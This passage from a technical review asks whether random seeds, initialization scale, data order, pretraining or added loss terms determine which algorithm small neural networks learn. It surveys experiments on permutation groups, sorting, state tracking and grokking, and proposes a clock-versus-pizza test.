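Chughtai and colleagues trained perceptrons with 50 different seeds to compose permutations of five objects. The group has 120 elements and six irreducible representations besides the trivial one, which sends every permutation to 1. The smallest of the six, called the sign, sends a permutation to 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and to −1 if it takes an odd number. The others use matrices with four, five or six rows.

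The networks most often learned two representations, usually the sign representation and a four-row one called the standard representation. Some learned different representations or more than two, but none of the 50 learned the six-row one. The seed therefore affected which representations a network learned, but some were much more likely than others.

Efficiency alone doesn't explain these odds. Multiplying the standard representation by the sign gives another four-row representation, which performs better for weights of the same size. The networks still learned the standard one more often, which wouldn't happen if training always found the most efficient solution. The networks also often learned five-row representations, although Chughtai and colleagues had expected them to prefer smaller ones.

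Chughtai and colleagues then trained perceptrons and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used the same general algorithm, based on multiplying matrices. They call this weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles but differ in their features and circuits. Their results contradict strong universality, which would require the same features and circuits in every network. Describing the networks in terms of cosets instead would change the account of the algorithm but not the variation between seeds.

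*Math for AI safety* (2026) treats the choice of representations as an open problem, because researchers still have to train a network to find out which ones it learns.

None of this shows that the seed can change which algorithm a network learns. For modular addition, the closest evidence is Zhong and colleagues' wide transformer with ordinary attention, which learned the pizza algorithm only after several attempts. This suggests that runs with the same settings had different outcomes, but Zhong and colleagues don't report how often each algorithm appeared.

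### Two ways to sort a list

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues reported a much clearer case in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (October 2026). They trained small transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers, typically drawn from 1 to 256. The network reads the numbers in random order, then a separator, and writes them out from smallest to largest. At each step, it has to find the smallest input number larger than the one it just wrote.

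The transformers had two layers with one attention head each, although one layer is enough for the task. They had no positional encoding, which normally marks each item's position in a sequence, because it can prevent a network from handling longer inputs. Every seed used the same training data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. All the networks in the comparison sorted lists of 16 perfectly.

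To find out which parts a network needed, Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer after training and counted how many lists the network still sorted correctly. Some seeds produced networks that still sorted every list, and the others produced networks that sorted almost none. Removing the first attention layer made every network fail. They call the solutions that don't need the second attention layer single-stage and the others two-stage.

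In a single-stage network, the first attention layer attends mostly to the correct next number but also to somewhat larger ones. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers each receive more than 4 percent of the attention. The network still gives the right answer when a wrong number gets the most attention, so Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that attention collects a few candidates and the later layers pick the right one.

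In a two-stage network, the first layer mostly handles small gaps between the current number and the next, and the second mostly handles larger ones. When the gap was 1, most two-stage networks still gave the right answer without their second attention layer. Gatmiry and colleagues also forced each attention layer to attend to a number of their choice and checked whether the network then output that number. Redirecting the second layer worked almost every time, but redirecting the first worked less often as the gap grew.

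At medium gaps, the first layer also seems to help the second by setting an upper limit for its search. In one test, with 250 as the current number, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The second layer then usually attended to a number between 250 and the chosen one. As they raised the chosen number, the second layer attended to higher numbers too, up to about 300. Without this intervention, the second layer attended most to the correct number about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the first.

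### Why only one of them sorts longer lists

Two-stage networks sorted longer lists almost perfectly, up to lists of all 256 numbers, while single-stage networks failed on them.

The reason is that longer lists are more crowded. If a list contains K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbors in the sorted list is

(N + 1)/(K + 1).

With N = 256, the average gap is about 15 for 16 numbers, 4 for 64 numbers and exactly 1 for all 256. Single-stage networks have trouble telling close numbers apart. At eight times the training length, the first attention layer of a single-stage network spread its attention over 8.7 candidates, compared with 3.1 in a two-stage network.

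The weakness appears even at the training length. Single-stage networks can't sort a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56, but two-stage networks can. Random testing would practically never reveal this, because the chance that a random list of 16 consists of consecutive numbers is about 2 in 10²³, and training covered only about 250 million lists. The two kinds of network therefore learned different functions, even though both had perfect accuracy on ordinary test lists.

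This also makes the case for distinct algorithms stronger than it is for the clock and the pizza. The sorting networks give different outputs for some inputs and need different layers to do the task, whereas networks that add without error give the same output for every possible input. Both sorting solutions could still be described as a repeated search for the next larger number, much as McCracken and colleagues describe clocks and pizzas as one abstract algorithm. The two-stage group is not completely uniform, since a minority of its networks needed the second attention layer even at a gap of 1.

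The link between the solution a network learns and how well it sorts longer lists depends on the setup. With two attention heads per layer, all the networks sorted longer lists, including single-stage ones. When training lists had fewer than 16 items, two-stage networks varied in how well they sorted longer lists, and none sorted them perfectly. The original pattern held in four-layer transformers, where those that needed only their first attention layer failed on longer lists and those that used more layers succeeded.

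### Finding a minimum and making change

Using the second layer isn't always an advantage. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Depending on the seed, the networks again learned either a single-stage or a two-stage solution, but on this task the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

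The two solutions have different weaknesses here. Two-stage networks make mistakes when many numbers are close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. Single-stage networks cope better with such crowding but have more trouble with repeated numbers. One possible reason is that copies of a wrong number add up. Attention gives each item a weight proportional to e raised to its score. If the minimum has score s₁ and each of n copies of the next number has score s₂, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

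s₁ − s₂ > ln n.

With ten copies, the lead has to be at least 2.3. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a second layer may help a network reach a lead that large.

In the third task, the network receives a set of coin values and an amount, and repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 and an amount of 67, it should write 42, 17, 7, 2, 1, 0. Training used sets of eight coins. Networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better with larger sets, though the relationship was weaker than in sorting. The networks also ranged more continuously between using the second layer and ignoring it, so they divide less clearly into two algorithms.

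For these two tasks, Gatmiry and colleagues deliberately chose an initialization scale at which both kinds of solution were about equally common. The experiments therefore show that both can occur, but not how often each would occur under typical settings.

### Steering the outcome with the initial weights

The initialization scale is the typical size of the random initial weights. Gatmiry and colleagues found that small changes to it in one layer could determine which sorting algorithm a network learned. They trained 100 seeds per setting on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 128:

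| Scale of layer 1 | Scale of layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

A plausible explanation is that a layer with larger initial weights gets larger gradients and develops first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second has developed, training doesn't push the second to become useful. This resembles the competition between frequencies, where a small early advantage also grows.

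Because the objective, optimizer and data were the same in all three settings, the results are direct evidence against the strict view that these alone determine the algorithm. With equal scales, the algorithm depends on the seed, but after a modest change in scale, networks learn the same algorithm with every seed. Steering had a small drawback, because some two-stage networks relied too much on the second layer when it started out too large, and did worse on longer lists.

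Changing the scale of both layers together had a less regular effect. With very small initial weights, each algorithm appeared about half the time. With very large ones, nearly every network was single-stage. Between these extremes, the more common algorithm varied with the scale.

In four-layer transformers with equal scales, none of the 50 seeds produced a network that needed only its first attention layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues halved the scale of the other three layers, 14 did.

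The seed matters only when the rest of the setup allows both algorithms. With numbers up to 64, nearly all networks were single-stage, and with numbers up to 512, most were two-stage. Larger embeddings had the opposite effect. With numbers up to 256, every network was two-stage at 32 entries per embedding and none was at 80. The odds were even at about 61. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that networks use the second layer when the task is hard for their size. Zhong and colleagues found a similar boundary between clocks and pizzas when they varied the attention rate.

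### Outcomes across hundreds of seeds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for such splits in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training transformers of many sizes, with 250 seeds per size for counting and 200 for ordinary addition. In the counting task, the network received two numbers and wrote out all the numbers from one to the other. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and was tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, it wrote the digits of the answer in reverse order, with lengths of 35 in training and 40 in the test.

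At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some networks handling the longer inputs well and others failing. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a measure based on the loss, so scoring answers as right or wrong doesn't fully explain them. Larger networks mostly succeeded more often, although on counting, the success rate fell as width increased over part of the range. One-layer networks counted almost perfectly up to 30 but failed at 60 at every width, so a better seed could not make up for having too few layers.

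These clusters are weaker evidence than the sorting experiment that networks learn different algorithms. Zhao and colleagues measured the networks' behavior without examining the computation behind it, and two networks could behave differently while following the same procedure with different precision. Their seeds also changed the data as well as the initial weights. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) tests every combination of three sets of initial weights and five data orders on addition, and attributes the large differences between runs to both factors.

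A grammar task gives clearer evidence that different random seeds can lead to different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. A network could move the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English requires, or move the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the English rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?".

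In one setting with six layers and 80 seeds, most networks followed the English rule on every such test sentence, and some never did. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 percent and applied neither rule consistently. The training data also included statements to copy, and their structure affected how likely a network was to learn the English rule. Even when all of these statements had a structure that favors the English rule, some networks still learned to move the first verb.

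## The case that earlier training or an added preference chooses the solution

A network can start training with weights learned on an earlier task instead of random ones, and these may favor one solution over another. An added preference, such as an extra loss term, acts while the network learns the task itself. Neither changes which answers are correct. The clearest evidence for both comes from language models that track shuffled objects. Experiments on modular addition have mostly measured how earlier training changes the speed of grokking.

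### Two ways to track shuffled objects

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformer language models to compose permutations of three or five objects. The model reads a sequence of permutations and, after each one, outputs the objects' current order. For each version of the task, they generated a million sequences of 100 permutations and used 90 percent of them for training.

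Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and the model reads four actions:

| Action | Resulting order | Parity of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the first two | BAC | odd |
| Swap the last two | BCA | odd |
| Move the first to the end | CAB | even |
| Swap the first two | ACB | odd |

A permutation is even or odd according to the number of swaps that produce it. Moving the first object to the end takes two swaps, so it is even. The parity of the final order depends only on how many of the actions are odd. Three are odd here, so the final order must be one of the odd orders, ACB, BAC or CBA. The even orders are ABC, BCA and CAB.

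A person would probably apply the actions one at a time, as in the table. A transformer that handled one action per layer would need 100 layers for 100 actions, and Pythia-160M, the model Li and colleagues used most, has only 12.

The associative algorithm combines neighboring actions first, which works because grouping doesn't affect the result. In the example, one layer combines the first two actions into "move the first to the end" and the last two into "swap the first and the last". The next layer combines these two results, which together take ABC to BCA and then to ACB. Each layer doubles the number of actions a position can cover, so seven layers are enough for 100 actions (2⁷ = 128).

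The parity-associative algorithm starts by counting the odd actions, which takes the same few layers however long the sequence is. That count leaves three candidates in the example. The model works out the rest by combining neighboring actions, much as the associative algorithm does. In models trained on three objects, Li and colleagues found that the internal activity grouped the six orders into three pairs, each with one even and one odd member. A model may, for example, pair orders that differ by a swap of the first two objects, such as CAB and ACB. The pair and the parity together then identify ACB. The pairings differed from model to model.

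Parity is a natural shortcut because it doesn't depend on the order of the actions. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, prove that with three objects, a model that ignores this order can determine only the parity of the result with certainty. They also trained small transformers from random weights. Those that composed permutations of three objects typically tracked only parity on sequences too long for them to track exactly. When they got the parity right, they gave the correct arrangement 33.3 percent of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing among the three arrangements with that parity.

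### Telling the two apart inside a model

Li and colleagues identified the algorithms by patching and probing. For patching, they made a copy of a sequence with a different first action. They then ran the model on the copy, but replaced one layer's activity at the first few positions with activity from the original sequence. If the output changed to the original's answer, activity at those positions still mattered in that layer.

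In an associative model, information about the first action moves toward the last position in jumps that double in length. The deeper the layer, the more positions the experimenter has to replace to change the answer. A parity-associative model shows the same pattern when the results of the two sequences have the same parity. When the parities differ, replacing positions after the early layers produces answers of the wrong parity, because the last position has already received the parity.

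Linear classifiers were trained to predict either the order or its parity from each layer's activity at the last position. In parity-associative models, parity could be predicted from early layers, where a classifier for the full order did only about as well as guessing among three candidates. In associative models, parity could be predicted only from the last layer or not at all.

The two methods always agreed on which algorithm a model used. Parity-associative models also contained attention heads that attended mainly to odd actions. In one model trained on three objects, such a head gave odd actions significantly more attention at 90 percent of the sequence lengths tested. The figure for the highest-scoring head in an associative model was 3 percent. Li and colleagues found no sign that any model applied the actions one at a time or computed the whole result in a few layers.

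They caution that a real model could show all these signs and still work differently in detail. Someone could also call the parity-associative algorithm an associative algorithm with a shortcut added. But the two kinds of model respond differently to the same patching intervention, which is stronger evidence of a difference than the overlapping measures provide for clocks and pizzas.

### Steering with an intermediate task

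Without steering, the algorithm a model learned depended largely on chance. Some models learned one algorithm and some the other, even when only the order of the training data differed. Li and colleagues tried up to 12 data orders, two model families (GPT-2 and Pythia) and several sizes. The model family and starting weights affected which algorithm a model learned, but size had little effect.

They then inserted a task between the starting weights and the training on three objects:

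| Starting weights | Intermediate task | Algorithm learned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, random or pretrained on text | none | about half each |
| Pythia, random | none | mostly parity-associative |
| Pythia, pretrained on text | none | mostly associative |
| GPT-2 or Pythia, random | topic-model documents | always associative |
| GPT-2 or Pythia, random | predicting parity | parity-associative |
| Pythia, pretrained on text | predicting parity | consistently parity-associative |
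| Control runs | predicting random symbols | same proportions as without the task |

After the intermediate task, every model trained on the same permutation problem, so the final objective didn't determine the algorithm by itself. The control with random symbols shows that extra training alone didn't determine it either.

The parity task has this effect because it teaches the first half of the parity-associative algorithm. In Pythia, the effect was strong enough to override text pretraining, which otherwise favored the associative algorithm.

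The effect of the topic-model documents is harder to explain. They were sequences of the six symbols for the permutations of three objects. Each document mixed four topics in its own proportions, and each topic had its own probabilities for the symbols. The model had to predict the next symbol, and nothing in the documents involved composing permutations. The best clue to the next symbol is how often each symbol has appeared so far, so this training rewards counting and ignoring order. One might have expected that to encourage parity. One difference is that a rough count is enough to recognize a topic, while parity requires an exact count, since missing a single odd action reverses the answer. Li and colleagues don't explain the effect, but a second topic model with different probabilities also produced it.

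An earlier training stage does not always affect which algorithm a network learns. In an appendix, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then on the first 25, the first 50 and all 100. They expected this to favor the associative algorithm because parity should be less useful for short sequences. Two models learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one, which is consistent with the even split that GPT-2 shows without the staged training.

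### How early the outcome shows

Models that end up with the parity-associative algorithm first learn to give the right parity for all 100 positions, and only then learn the exact order. Models that end up with the associative algorithm improve at parity and order together, starting with short sequences and moving to longer ones.

Li and colleagues classified the steered models after 10,000 updates instead of waiting for the full patching and probing results. With 900,000 training sequences, 128 sequences per update and 20 passes through the data, a full run has about 140,000 updates, so the algorithm was recognizable after about 7 percent of the run. For both parity and the exact order, they recorded the sequence length at which accuracy fell below 98 percent. They classified a model as associative if the two lengths were equal and as parity-associative if the parity length was greater.

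The five models trained on increasing lengths could also be told apart early by their algorithm. All five got both parity and order right on sequences of 25. When training moved on to sequences of 50, the associative models could handle them, but the others could not yet. However, the steering results only show which algorithm each model was developing at 10,000 updates and don't rule out a later change.

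### The order and variety of the training data

Data order can also change a network's training path without a separate earlier task. It varied by chance in the experiments by Li and colleagues, but researchers can also choose it deliberately to steer a network. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic with p = 9,973, using 0.3 percent of all input pairs. When the pairs were reshuffled in every pass, as is usual, test accuracy was 0.3 percent after 5,000 passes. With the same pairs in a fixed order, it reached 99.5 percent after 487 passes for one order and 659 for another. A third arrangement prevented learning.

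Order matters because each update changes the weights at which the network computes its next gradient. If the network trains on batch A and then on batch B with learning rate η, the second gradient is approximately

∇L_B − η · H_B · ∇L_A,

where L_A and L_B are the losses on the two batches and H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of L_B. The last term depends on which batch came first. With random reshuffling, these terms point in varying directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of updates. If a fixed order makes them point the same way, their sum grows in proportion to the number of updates. After 10,000 updates, that would make it 100 times as large.

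The order also determined the network's fundamental frequency, which matched the structure of the order and was the same for every seed LeDoux tested, whatever the initial weights. Ding and colleagues found that the initial strength of a frequency largely determines whether it survives, but their result holds for training without a deliberately structured order. Such an order can apparently override the initial weights. LeDoux's result concerns frequencies, however, and doesn't show that the order can switch a network from a clock to a pizza.

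The content of the training data can also select an algorithm. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyzes single-layer transformers on sequences in which a special token appears twice, and the network has to output whatever followed that token the first time. It can find the earlier occurrence and copy the next token, which is called an induction head, or it can learn where in the sequence the answer usually is. The network learns the induction head when the distance between the two occurrences varies enough in the training data, and the positional shortcut otherwise. This result is weaker evidence about the effect of training history than the steering experiments with permutations, because the training data differ between the two cases and the shortcut fails when the positions change.

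### Preferences added to the loss

A preference can be added without an earlier training stage. In another appendix, Li and colleagues attached a linear classifier to an early layer of the model and added its error to the loss. The classifier had to output the parity of the current order in one version, and both the parity and the current action in another. The model consistently learned the parity-associative algorithm in both versions. It usually generalized better when the classifier's output included the action, perhaps because this kept the early layer from discarding information that later layers need.

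This is direct evidence that an added loss can determine which of two algorithms a network learns while the correct answers stay the same. However, the loss specified a step of the desired algorithm, so the experimenter already had to know the algorithm and where in the network that step normally takes place.

More general preferences have so far had weaker effects on networks that grok modular addition. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) compares ordinary weight decay with two other penalties on addition mod 97. One penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights, which favors setting many of them to zero. The other favors weight matrices with few independent dimensions. In a multilayer perceptron, both penalties behaved like weight decay, and networks grokked sooner with a stronger penalty or a higher learning rate. The comparison measures how quickly the networks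 grokked, so it doesn't show whether they learned different circuits.

Sager and colleagues did find that such preferences change the circuit. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, spread the computation over more neurons. Giving each neuron a trainable multiplier and shrinking these multipliers during training concentrated it in fewer. In layers of 2,048 neurons, the networks with multipliers could be pruned to between 14 and 22 neurons before test accuracy fell below 95 percent, compared with 33 to 98 for the reference networks. None of these preferences acts directly on the step where the clock and the pizza differ. A comparable preference for the pizza could penalize logits whose size doesn't vary with a − b.

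### Transferred embeddings

Several groups have moved a trained embedding into a new network. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a small perceptron on addition mod 113 and used its embedding to initialize a larger network, which then generalized almost without delay. The method also worked with an eight-layer transformer as the larger network. It trained about five times faster than from scratch, even counting the time spent training the small network.

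Xu and colleagues took the small network's embedding at different points in its training and transferred it to the larger network, which did better the more the small one had generalized. They also tried fixed encodings. The network grokked after a delay when each number had a separate symbol, but when the encoding placed the numbers on seven circles, it generalized at the same time as it fitted the training pairs.

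Xu and colleagues measured the larger network's speed and accuracy but not which algorithm it learned. Their method did limit its representation. The small network's embedding had only four dimensions. The larger network's embedding was the product A · B, where A was the transferred table and B was a random matrix that turned its four columns into 128. Such a product never has more than four independent dimensions, even if training changes both A and B. Each circle needs two, so the larger network's embedding could contain at most two complete circles. Both the clock and the pizza algorithms start from circles, so this limit doesn't help tell which one the network learned.

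Other transfer experiments have the same limitation. In *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024), networks began learning sums of three numbers with an embedding learned on sums of two. In one setting, they grokked after an average of 1,087 steps, while networks without the transfer did not grok. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) shows that frozen embeddings from addition speed up grokking on expressions such as 2a + 3b. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) suggests a reason for the faster training when the task is predicting pseudorandom numbers. The embedding normally settles before the deeper layers make much progress, so a network that starts with a suitable embedding can skip that stage.

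Earlier training can also leave a recognizable representation in a later task. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports periodic features in the number embeddings of several pretrained language models. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on multiplication still built its logits from a few periods, including 2, 5 and 10. These findings, like the transfer from addition to subtraction in Sager and colleagues' networks, show that networks reuse what they have learned, but not that earlier training led a network to learn one algorithm rather than another.

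### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied how much of a pretraining run's history affects later learning. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The runs differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the data order. Because the cities appeared only as code strings, each network had to learn its own map from the statements.

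Next, they fine-tuned every network to report the angle between two line segments, each connecting two cities. In the training examples, either all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test examples mixed cities from the two regions, and an answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

All 278 networks finished pretraining with losses within 5 percent of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Only 62 networks scored above 20.5 percent, a threshold Yang and Park set just above the highest score a network can reach without a joint map. Most networks did well on new examples from a single region, whether or not they passed the mixed test.

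Pretraining loss predicted the outcome poorly. Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 best. Outcomes still varied when Yang and Park started fine-tuning each network from the point where it first reached a shared loss value. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretrained network. In a random sample of 43 networks, each fine-tuned ten times, differences between the pretrained networks accounted for 74 percent of the variance.

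Yang and Park paired the initial weights from each of ten runs with the data orders from the others to test whether the weights or the order mattered. A run's original score didn't predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other initial weights. A good result therefore seems to depend on the combination, although they trained each combination only once.

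They then tried to transfer a good network's advantage to two poor ones. One method trained the poor network to match the good one's predictions, and another trained it to match the good one's internal activity in the fifth of six layers. Accuracy on the mixed test was as follows:

| Treatment | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 7.5% |
| Copying predictions | 7.3% | 7.3% |
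| Copying predictions, with five times the weight | 11.0% | 10.4% |
| Copying the representation before fine-tuning only | 20%, later 13% | 10% |
| Copying the representation before and during fine-tuning | 28.0% | 27.1% |

Copying the good network's representation helped the poor networks learn the new task, while copying its predictions only made them behave more like it. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park gave networks the true coordinates of the cities internally, which raised accuracy from 17 to 90 percent. Giving each city the coordinates of another city had no such effect.

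The table also shows that most of the improvement depended on continuing to copy the representation during fine-tuning. Earlier training alone had a much smaller effect, so the successful treatment combines earlier training with an added preference.

In a more direct test of the effect of earlier training, Yang and Park pretrained networks without any statement that connected the two regions. Adding such statements during fine-tuning didn't make up for the omission, and none of 25 runs scored above 20.5 percent. Copying in the representation of a network pretrained on both regions together, again during fine-tuning, raised accuracy from 8 to 32 percent.

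Part of the result also holds for language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned Pythia-160M to combine two facts, such as the city a person lives in and the country that city is in. Copying a deep layer of a better run raised accuracy on new combinations from 22 to 40 percent, while holding the model close to its own earlier representation raised it only to 26 percent.

These experiments support the claim that pretraining history affects what later training can achieve. They are weaker evidence about the choice between algorithms, because most of the poor networks fail on the mixed test instead of solving it in another way. Yang and Park also didn't find a measurable property of the representation that reliably identifies the good networks.

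### A direct test with clocks and pizzas

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have first taught a network the clock or pizza algorithm and then trained it under conditions that favor the other. Sager and colleagues came closest by changing the learning rule after grokking, but none of their rules had produced the pizza algorithm.

The attention rate α that Zhong and colleagues introduced would make a direct test possible, because an experimenter can change it during training without adding or removing weights. Width, the other factor they varied, would be harder to change partway through a run.

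The experimenter would first train networks from scratch at many attention rates to find a low rate at which nearly all learn pizzas, a high rate at which nearly all learn clocks, and a middle rate at which each algorithm appears about half the time. The experimenter would then train one group of networks at the low rate and another at the high rate until both get every held-out pair right. Both groups would then continue training at the middle rate with the same data, optimizer and weight decay.

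If only current conditions matter, the groups should end up with the same mixture of algorithms as networks trained at the middle rate from the start. If history matters, the group that began with pizzas should keep more of them. With 24 networks per group, about four in five experiments would detect a difference as large as 70 versus 30 percent. A harder test would move each group all the way to the other's rate.

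The low attention rate should be above zero, because at zero the attention weights don't affect the output, so they would receive no gradient from the loss and weight decay would shrink them. The rate should also change gradually. Constant attention gives each of the two inputs a weight of 1, while ordinary attention divides a total weight of 1 between them. Raising α therefore also weakens the signal, and a sudden change could destroy the first solution and effectively restart training.

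A network might also keep its first algorithm because it already gets every pair right and receives little error signal. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the effective learning rate, which is the size of the updates relative to the weights, can trigger grokking at any point in training. The experimenter could therefore test this explanation by giving both groups the same temporary increase. The experimenter could also compare each network's full objective, including the weight penalty, with that of networks trained from scratch. Training history explains why a network keeps a solution that scores worse than theirs, but may not be needed to explain why it keeps one that scores better.

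The experiment would need several control groups. Some networks should stay at their original rate for the same number of updates, to show whether the algorithm changes anyway. Others should first train on random answers, to separate the effect of having learned an algorithm from the effect of having trained at all. A further group should receive only the embedding of a clock or pizza network, with new random weights elsewhere. If history has no effect in that group, any effect in the main groups must come from the later layers or attention. The clock and pizza groups should also start with similar frequencies, since some sets of frequencies may be more efficient than others.

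Zhong and colleagues report that networks often run several imperfect copies of the pizza in parallel, and a network may use different algorithms on different circles, so the measurements should not assume that every network is either a clock or a pizza. Looking at single neurons wouldn't be enough, because McCracken and colleagues found that neurons from a pizza network look identical to those in their general model once the numbers are relabeled. The experimenter should isolate each circle and measure how strongly its correct logit depends on a − b, with and without the companion circle at twice the frequency. These measurements would still be informative if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that the clock doesn't occur in practice, because they would show whether a network's past affects how it handles nearly opposite inputs.

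The sorting task could provide a similar test with less dispute about what counts as an algorithm. Gatmiry and colleagues steered their networks with the scale of the initial weights, which can't be changed once training has begun, but the range of the numbers can. An experimenter could train a network on a small range, which favors single-stage networks, then switch to a large one, which favors two-stage networks. Removing the second attention layer would then show whether the network has come to depend on it.

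## Whether the first solution lasts and whether it changes behavior on new inputs

If the training objective determines which solution a network learns, continued training should eventually replace the first solution with one that scores better on that objective, if one exists. Training history would then affect only how long the replacement takes. If history matters more than the objective, the first solution should remain even when later training favors another.

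A solution can last because nothing in training pushes the network away from it. A frequency in modular addition lasts for this reason, since other frequencies would work equally well. A solution can also last even though training favors another one, and only this kind of persistence shows that a network's history can outweigh its current objective. Circuit size in addition networks persists only in the first, weaker sense. Sager and colleagues found that it stayed nearly constant for 200,000 passes under either learning rule, but changed within 300 passes after they switched from the reference rule to credit equalization.

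### How quickly training erases the starting point

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how long the initial weights continue to affect a network. They trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They varied the scale σ of the initial weights in 25 steps from 0.1 to 2.5 and used ten seeds at each scale. Their measure, which they call initialization memory, is

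max A(σ) − min A(σ),

where A(σ) is the average test accuracy over the ten seeds at scale σ. The result is zero if the scale makes no difference to the final accuracy.

The main comparison involved five optimizers, including Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights directly along the gradient from a small batch of examples. With 128 examples per update, the results for a nine-layer network were as follows:

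| Training | Initialization memory (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, 300 passes | 26.5 |
| The same with 5,000 passes | about 26 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, weight penalty 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| SGD with a standard, well-tuned recipe | 0.0 |

In the first row, average test accuracy ranged from about 85 percent at the smallest scale to about 59 percent at the largest, although the networks fitted more than 99.5 percent of the training images at every scale. Training for 5,000 passes didn't help. The standard recipe, which combined a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, a weight penalty and altered copies of the images, gave the highest accuracy, 94.2 percent.

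The number of passes is therefore a poor measure of how much of the starting point training has erased. Das and colleagues propose three clocks instead, each for a different process that erases it:

- small random steps in SGD: (1/b) Σ η²
- a weight penalty: λ Σ η
- an adaptive optimizer such as Adam: Σ η

Here η is the learning rate, b is the number of examples per update, λ is the strength of the penalty, and the sums run over all updates.

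A network with only two weights shows why a penalty has this effect. Suppose it outputs abx for input x and is trained to output y. If the updates are extremely small, a² and b² change by the same amount, so the difference D = a² − b² keeps its initial value. For x = y = 1, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both fit the data exactly, but D is 0 for the first and 3.75 for the second, so the starting point determines which of them training reaches. A weight penalty of strength λ multiplies D by e^(−2λt) after training time t, so the two weights gradually become equal wherever they start.

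The larger networks behaved similarly. With a learning rate of 0.01, initialization memory was still 17.4 points when the penalty's clock had reached 0.94, by which time D in the two-weight network would have shrunk to 15 percent of its initial value. Memory was less than 1 point when the clock had reached 4.7, by which time D would have shrunk to less than 0.01 percent. The clock for plain SGD at the lowest learning rate reached only 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, which explains why the extra training achieved so little. Das and colleagues use the clocks to organize their results and don't claim to have proved them for full-sized networks.

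These results support the view that the objective and the optimizer determine which solution a network learns, but only with respect to the scale of the initial weights. Das and colleagues varied that scale and averaged over seeds, so their measure could be zero even if half the seeds led to one algorithm and half to another at every scale. It would certainly be zero for addition networks that all reach perfect accuracy, whatever mixture of the clock and pizza algorithms they used.

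Addition networks also show that training can erase the scale of the initial weights but preserve their influence on which frequencies the network uses. In the attention-rate sweep by Zhong and colleagues, the product of weight decay, learning rate and number of updates was 40, far above the value at which initial scale stopped affecting the image classifiers. Yet Ding and colleagues found that a frequency's initial strength still predicted whether it remained at the end of training with weight decay. Weight decay can shrink the weights without favoring one frequency over another.

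A more relevant version of the experiment would record each network's algorithm throughout training. The objective view predicts that networks with different seeds will converge on the algorithm that scores better. A stable split between the algorithms would support the history view, but only if one algorithm scores clearly worse, since otherwise the objective would give no pressure to replace either one.

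### Traces of the seed in language models

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that some effects of the initial weights survive much longer training. They first gave untrained transformers random sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. If all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely to be the top prediction, each would come first about 0.002 percent of the time. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, one seed made a single token the top prediction for 6.35 percent of the sequences, and another seed made a different token the top prediction for 10.2 percent.

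They then trained four smaller models from different seeds on the same roughly 10 billion tokens in the same order. To look for traces of the seed, they compared activity in the last hidden layer before and after training. They selected the units that were most active on average both times and correlated each unit's responses to the same random inputs before and after training. They then tested whether these correlations were higher than those between two sets of random numbers.

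The four models still differed after training on identical data. The p-values ranged from below 10⁻⁹ to 0.003 when the trained model came from the same initial weights, but none was below 0.035 when it came from other initial weights.

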